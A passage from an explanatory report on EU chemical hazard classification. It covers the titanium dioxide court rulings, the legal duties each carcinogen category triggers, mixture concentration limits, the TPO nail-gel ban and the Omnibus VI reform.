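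On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the General Court had gone too far by deciding for itself whether the density was appropriate, since that was a scientific question. It still upheld the annulment, on the narrower ground that an authority with wide discretion must be able to show that it used that discretion and considered every relevant factor. RAC's opinion mentioned clumping to explain where in the airways the dust settles, but nothing in it showed that RAC had considered clumping when it chose the density. The Court held that scientific uncertainty did not excuse this omission.

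So EU judges may check whether the experts considered a factor, but not decide what the experts should have concluded from it. The distinction is not sharp, because to fault RAC for leaving out clumping, the judges first had to accept that clumping mattered to the calculation, which is itself a modest scientific judgement.

The court also rejected the argument that no single study can be "decisive" when the law calls for a weight-of-evidence judgement. RAC may give some studies more weight than others, and judges may recognise that its conclusion depends on one of them. This weakened the Commission's case, because an error about the Heinrich study could then be enough to annul the classification even though other rat studies existed.

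### Whether particle form is an "intrinsic property"

The General Court had given a second reason for the annulment. CLP's cancer criteria cover substances with an "intrinsic property" to cause cancer, a phrase the regulation does not define. The judges read it literally, as "properties which a substance has in and of itself". They found that titanium dioxide did not qualify, because the danger came only from particles of a certain size and form, in quantities that overload the lungs. RAC itself had written that this danger was not intrinsic toxicity in the classical sense.

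The point about quantity is weak, because hazard categories do not account for exposure. A better argument for the General Court's reading is that the harm may have little to do with titanium dioxide as a chemical. In a reply to comments, ECHA's committee acknowledged that the same cancer profile may apply to other "poorly soluble low toxicity particles". If so, the hazardous property arguably belongs to fine dust in general. A warning on only one such dust might lead buyers to switch to another that is no safer.

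Ćapeta preferred a broad reading that includes hazards from a substance's "specific form, physical state, characteristic or use", because CLP aims at a high level of health protection. A worker who pours the powder may need the warning even if other powders should carry it too. An example from the public consultation also supports the broad reading. A national authority pointed out that titanium dioxide can also occur as fibres, which would presumably act like asbestos. That harm would also come from the particles' form, so a narrower reading could leave the fibres without a cancer warning, which would be odd.

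The Court of Justice did not decide whether the General Court's second reason was correct. It treated that reason as an extra, included for completeness, so the annulment would stand either way. The issue will probably return. pinfa, a flame retardant industry group, says in *Classification of TiO2 powder annulled* that the ruling is significant for all minerals that authorities might classify because of small particles alone, and gives talc as an example. Suppliers could use the General Court's reading to challenge a harmonised classification of talc, although RAC doubted that overload explained the talc tumours.

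### How industry and critics read the ruling

After the first judgment, the manufacturers' association announced that the court had ruled that titanium dioxide "is not a category 2 carcinogen by inhalation" (TDMA, 2022). The judges removed the legal classification because the authorities had made errors in reaching it. They did not find that the dust is harmless, though the statement is easily read that way.

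Mayer Brown (2025), the law firm that represented the association, welcomes the final judgment as a precedent for every EU decision based on complex science. It argues that under Ćapeta's approach, authorities could have made basic scientific errors without meaningful review. Fieldfisher agrees, and objects in particular to Ćapeta's suggestion that judges could still annul a "scientifically impossible" choice, since a company could hardly ever prove that. Mayer Brown adds that the General Court's reading of "intrinsic property" remains fully in effect. The Court of Justice has neither overturned nor endorsed that reading, so a later case could reject it.

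The consumer group foodwatch calls the final judgment contradictory because the Court of Justice found that the General Court had exceeded its powers but upheld the result. It also expects more lawsuits against hazard classifications. The charge of contradiction seems too strong, since an appeal court can reject a lower court's reasoning and still reach the same outcome for a sound reason. A more troubling complaint is that industry refused for years to give ECHA adequate information about very fine forms of the pigment. If that is right, companies can benefit in court from gaps in the evidence that they helped to create.

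The Dutch public health institute, RIVM (2025), still supports Category 2 as a precaution. It believes current knowledge can't completely rule out lung tumours in people with high exposure, though others argue that people are unlikely to inhale enough dust to overload their lungs. RIVM also wishes the court had defined "intrinsic property".

### What a grade needs to survive review

RAC might have saved the classification by briefly explaining why the density of solid particles was the right one to use. Repeating the calculation with a lower density would have been better still. It would have shown RAC, before the Commission acted, whether the overload remained acceptable or the category depended on an uncertain number.

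Fully explaining every number in an opinion would be impractical. The committee first has to identify the studies and calculations the category depends on, by asking whether it would change without them. It then has to explain those in full and answer any serious objections from the consultation.

Even for Category 2 ("suspected"), the General Court required the studies behind the classification to be reliable and acceptable. An authority therefore can't defend a badly explained reading of a study by pointing out that it chose the lower category.

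Good explanations don't help if the criteria are unclear. RAC had no agreed limit for how much overload makes a rat study unusable, and no definition of "intrinsic property". Lawmakers could have defined the term when they wrote CLP. Instead, its meaning came up in court after the Commission had acted, and was still unsettled more than nine years after France submitted its dossier.

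## Which legal duties each category triggers

A category matters to companies mainly because other laws refer to it. CLP itself requires little more than a correct label and suitable packaging. Under other laws, a carcinogen's category affects whether shops may sell it, whether farmers may spray it on crops and how long employers must keep the medical records of workers who handle it.

### Twenty laws that depend on CLP

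To map these laws, Kättström and colleagues searched the texts in ECHA's online list of EU chemicals legislation for CLP's regulation number, "hazardous" and "classif". They found 59 laws. Six were no longer in force and 33 attached no duties to CLP's hazard classes, which left 20. The researchers then listed every duty in those 20 laws, noted which hazard classes triggered it, and sorted the duties into seven types, ranging from prohibitions to requirements to provide information.

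CMR classification triggers duties in 19 of the 20 laws, all except the directive on aerosol dispensers, which refers only to physical hazards. Classification as dangerous only to aquatic life triggers duties in eight.

Seven of the laws contain prohibitions, covering biocides, pesticides, cosmetics, toys, exports of certain hazardous chemicals, the employment of young people, and the EU Ecolabel. Not all of them take carcinogens off the market. The Ecolabel law only withholds a voluntary environmental award, and the law on young people bans a kind of work rather than a product. REACH is not among the seven, although it stops companies from selling many carcinogens to the public. This seems to be because the researchers classify that rule as a restriction.

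The four laws with duties that depend on a harmonised classification are REACH, the cosmetics regulation and two regulations on medical devices.

### The main duties for carcinogens

The table covers a carcinogen with no other hazards. Mutagens and reproductive toxicants follow much the same pattern.

| | 1A | 1B | 2 | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | "Danger", "May cause cancer" | Same as 1A | "Warning", "Suspected of causing cancer" | No cancer warning |
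| **Sale to the public** | Not allowed once the substance is on a REACH list | Same as 1A | Allowed | Allowed |
| **Substance of very high concern** | Authorities may list it | Same as 1A | Not on this ground | Not on this ground |
| **Pesticide ingredient** | No approval, with narrow exceptions | Same as 1A, with one more exception for some substances | Approval possible, but not as "low-risk" | Approval possible, including as "low-risk" |
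| **Biocide ingredient** | No approval unless one of three conditions applies | Same as 1A | Approval possible | Approval possible |
| **Workers** | Employers reduce use, monitor health and keep records for 40 years | Same as 1A | Employers assess and prevent risks; no workers under 18 | No duties specific to cancer |
| **Toys** | Not allowed without an exemption | Same as 1A | Same as 1A | No ban based on category |
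| **Waste** | Hazardous waste from 0.1% | Same as 1A | Hazardous waste from 1% | Not hazardous on this ground |

Some of these duties are bans that apply whatever the exposure. Others ban a use unless a company shows that it is safe or necessary. The rest leave the substance on the market but require someone to assess the risk, control it or pass on information.

### Automatic bans

The clearest automatic ban is the REACH rule on sales to the public. Under ECHA's *Annex XVII to REACH*, a company may not sell the general public a listed category 1A or 1B carcinogen, mutagen or reproductive toxicant, or a mixture that contains one at or above a set concentration. The packaging must carry the words "Restricted to professional users".

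The ban applies even if a company can show that consumers would not breathe in or touch enough of the substance to be harmed. The rule itself lists the exceptions, which include medicines, cosmetics and medical devices (all covered by their own laws), artists' paints, motor fuels, and fuels sold in closed systems such as gas bottles. Without the exception for motor fuels, the ban would stop filling stations from selling petrol to the public, because petrol contains benzene, a Category 1A carcinogen.

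These restrictions apply to newly classified substances only once the Commission has added them, by regulation, to lists attached to REACH, as it did in Regulation 2023/1132 (European Commission, 2023). The Commission does not have to assess the risk of consumer use first, so the classification largely settles the outcome. HSA, Ireland's health and safety regulator, describes the restrictions as applying automatically after classification, which leaves out the listing step.

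The ban covers chemicals and mixtures, not objects such as shirts. For objects, REACH gives the European Commission a simplified procedure for restricting 1A and 1B substances. The Commission has used it to restrict 33 CMR substances in clothing, textiles and footwear. A 1A or 1B classification makes a restriction easier to adopt, but officials still choose which substances and products to cover.

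A 1A or 1B classification makes a substance eligible for listing as a substance of very high concern, but here too authorities decide whether to propose it. A Category 2 cancer classification does not make a substance eligible. Once a substance is listed, the EU can then require companies to obtain permission for each use.

### Bans with a way out

Companies need approval before they can sell biocides and pesticides, so they already have to submit evidence to a regulator, and the hazard category changes what they have to prove.

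For biocides, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) rules out active ingredients in CMR Category 1A or 1B unless the applicant shows at least one of three things. The conditions below come from the text that the European Union (2022) consolidated in April 2022:

- the risk from exposure is negligible even under realistic worst-case conditions, for example because the product stays in a closed system;
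- the substance is essential to prevent or control a serious danger to health or the environment;
- refusing approval would harm society disproportionately, compared with the risk of using the substance.

Only the first condition requires the use to be safe. Under the other two, regulators may accept a real cancer risk because the alternative is worse. Regulators must give particular weight to whether suitable substitutes exist. An approval of this kind lasts at most five years, instead of the usual maximum of ten for a first approval. Companies may use the substance only in countries where one of the conditions holds.

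*Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) governs pesticides. Under the version consolidated in November 2022 (European Union, 2022), regulators must check an active ingredient for a short list of hazards, including the CMR classes, before they examine anything else about it. If the ingredient fails this check, the assessment normally stops. A 1A or 1B carcinogen fails unless people's exposure would be negligible.

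EU law also has an emergency exception for pesticides needed to control a serious danger to plant health that nothing else can contain. It lasts up to five years, and countries that use it must draw up a plan to phase the pesticide out. This is one of the rare places where EU law treats 1A and 1B differently. The exception excludes all 1A carcinogens and 1A reproductive toxicants. It can cover 1B reproductive toxicants, as well as 1B carcinogens that have a threshold, meaning a dose below which they do not cause cancer.

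A Category 2 carcinogen can get ordinary approval as a pesticide, but it cannot qualify as a "low-risk" active substance.

The biocides regulation also included an unusual rule that combined two weaker grades of evidence. Until the Commission adopted criteria for endocrine disruptors, regulators had to treat a substance as one if it was in Category 2 for both cancer and reproductive toxicity. That was enough to exclude it in the same way as a Category 1A or 1B carcinogen, even though both harms were only suspected. The rule arguably treated these suspicions as evidence of a hormonal effect, although neither harm has to involve one.

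Toys have the strictest rules of the products covered here. From 1 August 2030, Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 bans substances in toys if they have a harmonised classification in CMR Category 1A, 1B or 2. The directive in force until then also bans carcinogens of every category, according to Kättström and colleagues.

Under the new regulation, a banned substance can get an exemption only if it meets three conditions. ECHA must find that its presence is safe, taking account of children's vulnerability and their exposure from other sources, and that no suitable alternative exists. REACH must also not already prohibit the substance in consumer goods. ECHA normally has 12 months to give its opinion and must review it at least every five years.

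A biocide can be exempted from its ban by meeting any one of three conditions, so it doesn't always have to be shown safe. A toy ingredient must meet all of its conditions, so even an ingredient shown to be safe stays banned if a manufacturer could use something else. "Banned unless shown safe" is therefore only a rough description of these laws.

The regulation allows traces of a banned substance if good manufacturing practice cannot avoid them and the toy is still safe. The ban doesn't cover batteries, or electronic parts in which the substance is completely out of children's reach.

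The cosmetics regulation bans all three grades too, but a Category 2 ingredient can stay in use if the EU's expert committee finds it safe.

### Duties to assess, protect and inform

Apart from bans, the heaviest duties fall on employers. Under the EU's directive on carcinogens and mutagens at work, employers must assess workers' exposure to a substance, reduce its use and take measures to prevent harm. They must also monitor workers' health, keep the medical records for at least 40 years and report cancers that result from exposure. The directive applies to companies through national law. Latvia's version, published on the official legal database Likumi.lv, covers substances in Categories 1A and 1B and a list of specific carcinogens and processes.

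Records have to last for decades because many cancers appear long after exposure. They could also help researchers who later study whether a substance causes cancer in people. But the directive requires these records for substances already in Category 1, not for those in Category 2, where more human evidence would be most useful.

For Category 2 carcinogens, employers follow the general directive on chemicals at work, which requires them to find out which hazardous substances are present, assess the risks, take preventive measures and give workers the relevant information. A few duties apply to carcinogens of every category. Kättström and colleagues list a ban on people under 18 working with them, and a duty to assess the exposure of workers who are pregnant, have recently given birth or are breastfeeding.

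Suppliers must give business customers a safety data sheet for a hazardous substance in any of the three categories.

Waste law also applies to all three categories, but at different concentrations. Waste counts as carcinogenic if it contains at least 0.1% of a 1A or 1B substance or at least 1% of a Category 2 substance. Whoever handles hazardous waste must package and label it, send an identification document with it and keep records of the quantities. Authorities must regularly inspect the businesses involved.

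### The step between "presumed" and "suspected"

Apart from the emergency exception for pesticides, every row of the duty table is the same for 1A ("known") and 1B ("presumed"). The important legal step is therefore between "presumed" and "suspected".

A mouse study moved the hypothetical Solvent X from Category 2 to 1B. That change would rule out most approvals as a pesticide or biocide and, once the EU had harmonised the classification, sale to the public. Much later, a large study of workers established that the solvent causes cancer in people, which moved it to 1A. If it had still been in 1B at that point, the move would have changed almost none of the legal duties attached to it, even though the worker study removed the most important doubt.

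This arrangement makes sense because duties limited to Category 1A would often take effect only after workers or consumers had developed cancer. They would never have applied to a mutagen, since none has been classified in 1A.

Category 2 sometimes triggers the same duties as Category 1. Several of these cases involve people who need extra protection, such as children playing with toys or teenagers at work. REACH also restricts all three grades (1A, 1B and 2) in tattoo ink, which goes directly into the skin. In other cases the company loses only an advantage, such as "low-risk" status for a pesticide or the Ecolabel. Acting on suspicion burdens the company less in these cases because it can still sell the product.

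### How concentration limits work

Most products are mixtures, and many contain only a little of any hazardous ingredient, so CLP sets concentration limits. ReachOnline's *Classification criteria for mixtures* reproduces the limits for carcinogens, which are percentages by weight for solids and liquids. A mixture with at least 0.1% of a Category 1A or 1B carcinogen gets the same category as that ingredient. For a Category 2 carcinogen, the limit is 1%.

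Suppose a company makes a cleaning liquid with one carcinogenic ingredient and no other hazards. The ingredient makes up 0.5% of the liquid, or 5 grams per kilogram. The company then raises this to 1.5%, or 15 grams per kilogram.

| Category of the ingredient | Liquid with 0.5% | Liquid with 1.5% |
|---|---|---|
| **1A** | Category 1A; "Danger"; no sale to the public once the ingredient is on the REACH list | Same as at 0.5% |
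| **1B** | Category 1B; otherwise the same as for 1A | Same as at 0.5% |
| **2** | No cancer category or warning; safety data sheet on request | Category 2; "Warning"; safety data sheet required; sale to the public allowed |
| **Unclassified** | No cancer duties | No cancer duties |

A liquid containing 0.5% of a Category 1B ingredient carries a cancer warning and can be sold only to professionals. If the ingredient is in Category 2 instead, the liquid can be sold in supermarkets without any mention of cancer. At 1.5% of a Category 2 ingredient, shoppers can still buy it, but it carries a warning.

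The company could also avoid a duty by using less of the ingredient. If the ingredient is in Category 2, cutting it from 1.5% to 0.9% removes the warning from the bottle. A Category 1B ingredient would have to be cut to below 0.1%. These thresholds give companies a reason to use less of a carcinogen, but not necessarily to replace it.

CLP compares each carcinogen in a mixture with the concentration limit separately. A liquid containing 0.08% each of two Category 1B carcinogens is not classified as carcinogenic because neither reaches the 0.1% limit, even though they total 0.16%.

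Testing the finished liquid would rarely help the company avoid a category, because classifiers normally work from the ingredients. They may use tests on a whole mixture case by case, if the results are conclusive and show effects that were not evident from the ingredients.

The tenfold gap between the limits is hard to justify by toxicity, since the category does not reflect potency. In practice, the higher limit makes allowance for doubt by letting a product contain more of a substance before the duties begin when the harm is less certain.

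Potency does have some influence, because the EU can set a specific concentration limit for a substance in its harmonised classification. That limit then replaces the general one in the REACH ban on public sales. A very potent carcinogen can therefore trigger the duties at a lower concentration than a less potent one in the same category.

Reproductive toxicants in categories 1A and 1B have a different general limit, 0.3%. The toy regulation uses neither limit to enforce its ban. Its recitals, the opening paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, describe the CLP limits as "not sufficiently protective for children".

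### "Meets the criteria" or "is classified"

A law that relies on CLP's categories can refer to them in several ways, and the wording affects both when a duty starts and who has to decide that it applies. Kättström and colleagues found three versions:

- substances that "meet the criteria" for a category;
- substances "classified as" belonging to the category;
- substances classified in Part 3 of Annex VI to CLP, which is the list of harmonised classifications.

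The first is the broadest, because a substance can meet the criteria as soon as the evidence is strong enough, even if no company or authority has classified it yet. The second is less clear, because it might cover only substances that a supplier has actually classified, or also those that suppliers ought to classify. The researchers treated the first two as equivalent but warned that the ambiguity could confuse companies. The third is the narrowest and the easiest to check.

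Suppose Solvent X has enough animal evidence for Category 1B, and its suppliers label it accordingly, but the EU has not harmonised its classification. A biocide regulator must already apply the stricter rules, because these cover substances classified in 1A or 1B "or which meet the criteria". The REACH ban on public sales does not apply yet. Since harmonisation takes years, consumers could still buy the solvent long after its suppliers had concluded that it probably causes cancer.

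The broad wording suits biocides and pesticides because an authority examines every active ingredient before approval. It can ask for missing data and decide for itself whether the ingredient meets the criteria. Nobody examines most household chemicals in this way. A shop inspector can check whether a substance is on a list, but cannot be expected to evaluate rat studies. Under the broad wording, a company might also break the law unknowingly if it reasonably interpreted an uncertain study differently from the authorities.

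The new toy regulation came after the mapping by Kättström and colleagues. It uses the narrow wording, so toys will become a fifth area where a harmonised classification triggers duties. The narrow wording should make the toy ban easier to enforce, but the ban will not cover a carcinogen that only its suppliers have classified. The general requirement that toys must not harm health through their chemicals still applies to such a substance.

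A law's wording also affects what happens when a court annuls a harmonised classification, as with titanium dioxide. Duties tied to the list of harmonised classifications end when the entry is removed. If the law refers to the classification criteria instead, someone could still argue that the substance meets them, even without a harmonised classification.

A law that names particular CLP hazard classes can also go out of date, because lawmakers have to amend it to cover new ones. No amendment is needed if the law covers every hazard class. When the EU created classes for endocrine disruptors, laws that mentioned only carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants did not cover them. The new toy regulation names both categories of endocrine disruptor.

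Some references are unclear. The Ecolabel regulation excludes substances that are "toxic" under CLP, but CLP has no single class with that name. Kättström and colleagues point out that the word could mean acute toxicity, damage to particular organs, or both.

Different laws can also treat the same substance inconsistently. In earlier research, the same group found stricter rules for antimicrobial substances in biocidal products than in cosmetics, although people may put cosmetics directly on their skin.

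### Shared criteria, different duties

The EU's legal duties are not part of the GHS. The United Nations text says the system is not intended to harmonise decisions about managing risk, such as limits on workers' exposure, and leaves these to national authorities. Under the building-block approach, countries therefore share the criteria for a category but choose which legal duties it triggers.

Countries can also choose different blocks for different sectors. Transport rules generally cover immediate dangers such as fire, explosion and acute poisoning, but not cancer, because transport workers are usually exposed for shorter periods. A drum may therefore need a cancer warning in a factory but no cancer pictogram during transport. Countries that merge 1A and 1B should keep a name such as "Category 1" or "1A/B" and not renumber the categories below it.

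Great Britain has kept much of the EU's approach. HSE notes that British law bars the sale of 1A and 1B substances to the public, and also uses classifications in its rules on pesticides, biocides, cosmetics and workplaces. But Britain now makes its own classification decisions, so similar laws can produce very different results for the same substance. If the EU adopts RAC's Category 1B for talc and Britain gives it no category, Britain would require no cancer warning on household fillers and paints that contain talc, while the EU could end up banning their sale to the public unless it made an exception.

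The US workplace rule also uses the GHS cancer categories, but it mainly requires companies to tell workers about hazards through labels, safety data sheets and training. Putting a substance in Category 1 does not stop anyone from selling it to the public, because OSHA regulates workplaces and other agencies handle consumer products and pesticides.

The US rule is stricter than CLP for mixtures that contain a Category 2 carcinogen. According to the SCHC-OSHA Alliance, a mixture needs a cancer classification if it contains at least 0.1% of a carcinogen in any category. If the cleaning liquid contains 0.5% of a Category 2 ingredient, a US supplier must put the cancer information in the safety data sheet but can choose whether to put a warning on the label. An EU supplier would not have to classify the liquid and would provide a data sheet only if a customer asked. At 1.5%, the US supplier must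 also put the warning on the label.

OSHA also has detailed standards for particular carcinogens, such as benzene, with requirements that include exposure limits and medical checks. These duties apply to named substances, regardless of GHS category. If OSHA has already determined that one of these substances is a carcinogen, suppliers must classify it as one. For these substances, the regulation came first and determines the classification, whereas in the EU a cancer classification often leads to stricter regulation.

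## What happened when one nail-gel ingredient moved up a category

TPO (trimethylbenzoyl diphenylphosphine oxide) makes gel nail polish harden under an ultraviolet lamp. Manufacturers also use it in inks and in coatings for wood, plastic and metal. The EU put it in Category 2 for reproductive toxicity in 2012 and moved it to Category 1B from 1 September 2025. On that day EU nail salons had to stop using gels that contained it, including those already in stock, even though the EU's consumer-safety committee had found professional use safe about ten years earlier.

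### From Category 2 to a ban

The dates below come mostly from HPRA's *TPO added to European Union list of prohibited ingredients* (2025), a notice from Ireland's health products regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2012 | The EU classifies TPO in Category 2 |
| 2013 | The EU bans TPO in cosmetics; industry asks for a safety review |
| March 2014 | The safety committee finds up to 5% safe in nail products for professional use only |
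| June 2020 | Sweden proposes Category 1B |
| September 2021 | RAC, ECHA's risk assessment committee, agrees |
| January 2024 | The EU publishes the new classification |
| May 2025 | The Commission adds TPO and 21 other substances to the list of banned cosmetic ingredients |
| 1 September 2025 | The classification and the ban both take effect |

(The Commission dates the safety finding to 2015.)

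Titanium dioxide's manufacturers fought its classification up to the EU's highest court. With TPO, a supplier, IGM Resins, wrote the first draft of Sweden's proposal. ECHA's *Response to comments document (RCOM)* (2021) shows that only Germany, France and Finland commented on the reproductive evidence during the consultation, and all three supported 1B. The nail trade may not have noticed the proposal, since its list of uses covers inks and coatings but doesn't mention nail products.

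### The study that justified Category 1B

The evidence for Category 2 already included a 90-day study in which every male rat given 300 or 1,000 milligrams of TPO per kilogram of body weight a day had shrunken, damaged testes, about half the normal weight. But researchers in these early studies examined organs and did not test whether the animals could still reproduce.

ECHA's *Background document to the Opinion proposing harmonised classification and labelling* (2021), which includes RAC's evaluation, describes a 2019 laboratory experiment on rats. Groups of ten males and ten females received 0, 60, 200 or 600 milligrams of the ingredient per kilogram of body weight a day through a stomach tube, for ten weeks before mating and during mating. At the top dose, all ten males had severe damage to the testes and very few sperm. Three of the nine surviving females did not mate, and none of the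 other six became pregnant. At 200 milligrams, every female conceived, but two of the ten pairs ended up with no living young, and RAC linked one of these failures to damage in the male. RAC found no effect of treatment at 60 milligrams.

RAC also had to rule out general poisoning as the cause. Males on the top dose weighed 13% less than untreated males and had short spells of lethargy. RAC did not consider these effects marked toxicity, and France argued that they were too mild to explain the infertility.

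France argued that this screening study's small size strengthened the case for a higher category. A study with so few animals can easily miss an effect, so an effect that shows up clearly is probably large. That seems right here. All ten treated males had severe damage and none of the ten untreated males did, which chance does not plausibly explain, and the earlier studies had found damage in the same organ.

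RAC graded harm to unborn young separately and put it in a lower category, Category 2. In another rat study, ten foetuses from five litters had bent limb bones at the top dose, compared with one foetus in the untreated group. Several publications suggest that such bones straighten after birth, but nobody had followed these animals long enough to check. A rabbit study found no relevant harm, but RAC called it inconclusive because the doses were too low to affect even the mothers. TPO's hazard code, H360Fd, includes both grades. The capital F means that TPO may damage fertility, and the small d means that it is suspected of damaging the unborn child.

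### How potent TPO is

RAC also considered TPO's potency, to decide whether mixtures needed a special concentration limit. Sweden had calculated the ED10, the dose at which an effect appears in 10% more animals than in the untreated group. The fertility index, the share of mated females that became pregnant, fell from 100% at 200 milligrams to 0% at 600. Sweden assumed a straight line between the two, and RAC accepted the result:

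(600 − 200) ÷ 100 = 4 milligrams per percentage point

200 + (10 × 4) = 240 milligrams per kilogram a day

ECHA's guidance treats anything between 4 and 400 as medium potency, so TPO kept the general limit of 0.3%.

For a person weighing 60 kilograms, 240 milligrams per kilogram is 14.4 grams a day, the amount in 288 grams of gel at the old 5% limit. This doesn't show that the gel was safe, because safety assessors require a wide margin below doses that harm animals. But the cosmetics ban followed from the category alone, regardless of this dose.

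### What "presumed" means for a salon owner

HPRA describes Category 1B as covering effects that are "possible" but need confirmation by further research. In CLP, 1B is the "presumed" grade, and the classification needs no further studies. HPRA's description fits Category 2 better, and a salon owner who read it could reasonably think the EU had banned TPO before the research was finished.

Nobody has shown that TPO harms human fertility. Finland noted in the consultation that there were no human data, but it found no evidence that the effect was specific to rats, so it treated the effect as relevant to people.

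### Article 15 of the Cosmetics Regulation

Article 15 makes the cosmetics ban follow from the harmonised classification. A Category 2 substance is banned unless the Scientific Committee on Consumer Safety (SCCS) finds it safe, which is how TPO came back into nail products after the 2013 ban. For Categories 1A and 1B, a company must request an exemption, known as a derogation, and meet all of these conditions, which the European Commission's *Q&A* (2025) on TPO lists:

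- the SCCS finds the use safe;
- no suitable alternative exists;
- the request covers a particular use of the product, with known exposure;
- the substance complies with food safety requirements.

The last condition makes more sense for lipstick than for nail gel. The Commission has since proposed to remove it, as NATRUE's *Joint industry QA on Omnibus VI* (2026) notes.

The move to 1B therefore made the test harder in two ways. The old safety finding no longer counted, because the Commission requires a new SCCS opinion once a substance reaches Category 1, and safety alone was no longer enough to pass the test.

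Nobody requested a derogation for TPO before the Commission adopted the ban. The condition on alternatives probably discouraged companies. The Commission advised salons to ask their suppliers for gels without TPO, and if such gels worked well enough, a request would have failed even with a favourable safety opinion.

The Commission says that without a derogation it had no discretion to allow continued use. Member states still voted on the ban, with 25 in favour, one against and one abstention. HPRA says in its notice that ingredients are banned when scientific assessments show a potential risk to consumers. For TPO, the new assessment covered only the hazard, and nobody reassessed the risk from hardened gel on a fingernail.

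### No time to use up stock

EU product law distinguishes between *placing* a product on the market, which means supplying it for the first time, and *making it available*, which covers every later supply in the course of business. The ban stopped both on the same day, so a wholesaler could not sell its remaining stock or even give it to another business.

The Commission also counted using the gel in a manicure as making it available, so technicians could not finish bottles they had bought legally. Consumers who already owned a bottle could keep using it at home, though the Commission advised against it. This was odd, because the ingredient had been legal only in professional products, and only because the SCCS had found professional use safe.

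Companies did have some warning. The EU published the classification about 20 months before it applied, and Article 15 made the consequence easy to predict. A manufacturer that keeps up with chemical law could have changed its recipe in that time. But the EU published the ban itself less than four months before it took effect, and a small salon could hardly be expected to read classification regulations.

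A Category 1B classification does not have to lead to such an abrupt ban. Great Britain also puts TPO in Category 1B, according to HSE's *Identification of diphenyl(2,4,6-trimethylbenzoyl)phosphine oxide as SVHC*, but the UK had not yet banned it in cosmetics when Chemistry World published *Why has the EU banned a key chemical in gel nail products?*

### The Omnibus VI reform

Before the TPO ban began, the Commission had proposed making the rules more flexible as part of Omnibus VI, a package of changes to chemical laws. Parliament adopted the final version on 22 October 2026, by 477 votes to 59 with 41 abstentions. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, followed on 19 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

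The main change for cosmetics is a set of staggered withdrawal periods, described in *Chemicals*, a European Parliament press release on the deal that negotiators reached in June.

| Situation | Last new products | Last sales of stock |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody requests a derogation | 6 months after the ban takes effect | 12 months after the ban takes effect |
| Request refused because the use is unsafe | 3 months after the decision | 9 months after the decision |
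| Request refused because a suitable alternative exists | 24 months after the decision | 36 months after the decision |

Under these rules, companies could have placed new TPO gels on the market until March 2026 and sold their stock until September 2026. The Commission had proposed corresponding periods of 12 and 24 months for ingredients that nobody defends. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Council and Parliament strike deal to simplify requirements for chemical products* describes the periods as proportional to the risks. This explains why the longest ones apply to products refused only because they could be replaced.

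The periods also give a company a reason to apply even if it expects to lose because alternatives exist. The withdrawal period starts only after the decision, so applying may still gain the company years of sales. IKW's *Omnibus VI on Chemicals* reproduces a recital, proposed during the negotiations, that puts the SCCS safety review at a minimum of twelve months. Adding the 36 months in the table gives at least four years of sales from the date of the request. That may be acceptable if the SCCS has found the use safe, but if it finds the use unsafe, the product could still be on sale 21 months or more after the request.

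Accounts differ on how long companies have to apply. Parliament's press release gives them up to 12 months from the new classification. Premium Beauty News' *EU* (2026), a trade news report on the October vote, gives three months from the date the classification takes effect. The starting date also matters. TPO's classification was published in January 2024 and applied from September 2025, so 12 months from publication would have ended long before three months from application. Companies should use the deadline in the regulation itself, which is due in the EU's Official Journal before the end of 2026.

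### The rejected exemption for swallowing and inhaling

The Commission had also wanted to end the automatic ban in certain cases where a substance's classification was based on swallowing or inhaling it rather than on skin contact, as Personal Care Insights' *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal* explains. Parliament and the Council rejected this.

There is a reasonable case for such an exemption, because a substance that is hazardous to breathe in as a dry powder may pose little risk in a face cream. But people swallow some of their lipstick and breathe in hairspray, so the exemption would have to depend on the product as well as the substance.

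In the decisive study, researchers chose to give rats TPO by mouth, so the results don't show that it is harmless on skin. Nobody had measured how much passes through the skin, but according to the Swedish proposal, the molecule's size and solubility in fat favour absorption. An exemption based only on how researchers gave a substance to animals could therefore have covered one that also does harm through the skin. Requiring proof that other routes are safe would avoid this, but far fewer substances would qualify.

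### Is the step too steep?

Critics of the TPO ban have a good point about risk. The gel and people's exposure to it were the same on 1 September as the day before. The new study did not clearly overturn the old safety finding either. In the older 90-day study, the researchers attributed no damage to TPO at 100 milligrams per kilogram. In the new one, RAC found no effect of treatment at 60, which is not dramatically lower, so a second safety review might well have reached the same conclusion as the first.

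But the SCCS had reached its conclusion before anyone knew that TPO could make every male in a test group infertile. It was reasonable to ask for a new opinion and to expect the companies that profit from the ingredient to request it. If regulators had needed to prove a risk from each product before acting, the ban could have taken years longer, and companies would have had a reason to prolong the argument. An automatic rule also treats all companies alike, including those that can't afford lobbyists.

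Much of the complaint is about how quickly the ban took effect. Since no company tried to keep TPO, it is hard to argue that the ingredient was irreplaceable. The avoidable cost fell on businesses with unsold or half-used bottles, and Omnibus VI deals with that directly. But it also allows up to a year of further exposure, which matters most for nail technicians, who handle the gels every day. Six and twelve months seem a fair compromise for a product that once passed a safety review, but they are harder to defend for a high-exposure ingredient that nobody has reviewed.

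Omnibus VI still leaves it to companies to start a new safety review. If the law had required one as soon as RAC adopted its opinion in September 2021, the SCCS could have finished well before the ban, even if it had taken twice the twelve-month minimum. Salons would then have known whether the product they were giving up was dangerous or just replaceable.

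## How much evidence each duty should require

The EU moved TPO from Category 2 to 1B because of a new rat study, and nail salons had to stop using it. Whether that was enough evidence for a ban depends on what the ban costs and how much harm it could prevent. A warning label costs little, so a weak suspicion can justify one. A ban costs far more and usually needs firmer evidence, but a low probability of harm can justify one if the possible harm is large enough.

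### A rule for choosing a duty

A duty is worth imposing if the harm it should prevent, on average, exceeds its cost:

p × e × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that the hazard is real, *L* is the loss if it is real and nobody acts, *e* is the share of that loss the duty would avert, and *C* is the cost of the duty, including what companies pay and what users lose. *L* depends on how bad the harm is, how potent the substance is, and how many people come into contact with it.

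Suppose L is 1,000 (in millions of euros, say) and officials can impose one of three duties, or none. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Duty | Cost (C) | Share averted (e) | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label** | 1 | 5% | 50p − 1 |
| **Restriction** | 100 | 50% | 500p − 100 |
| **Ban** | 400 | 100% | 1,000p − 400 |

The label is worth having when 50p exceeds 1, that is, when p is above 0.02. Below that, the best choice is to impose no duty.

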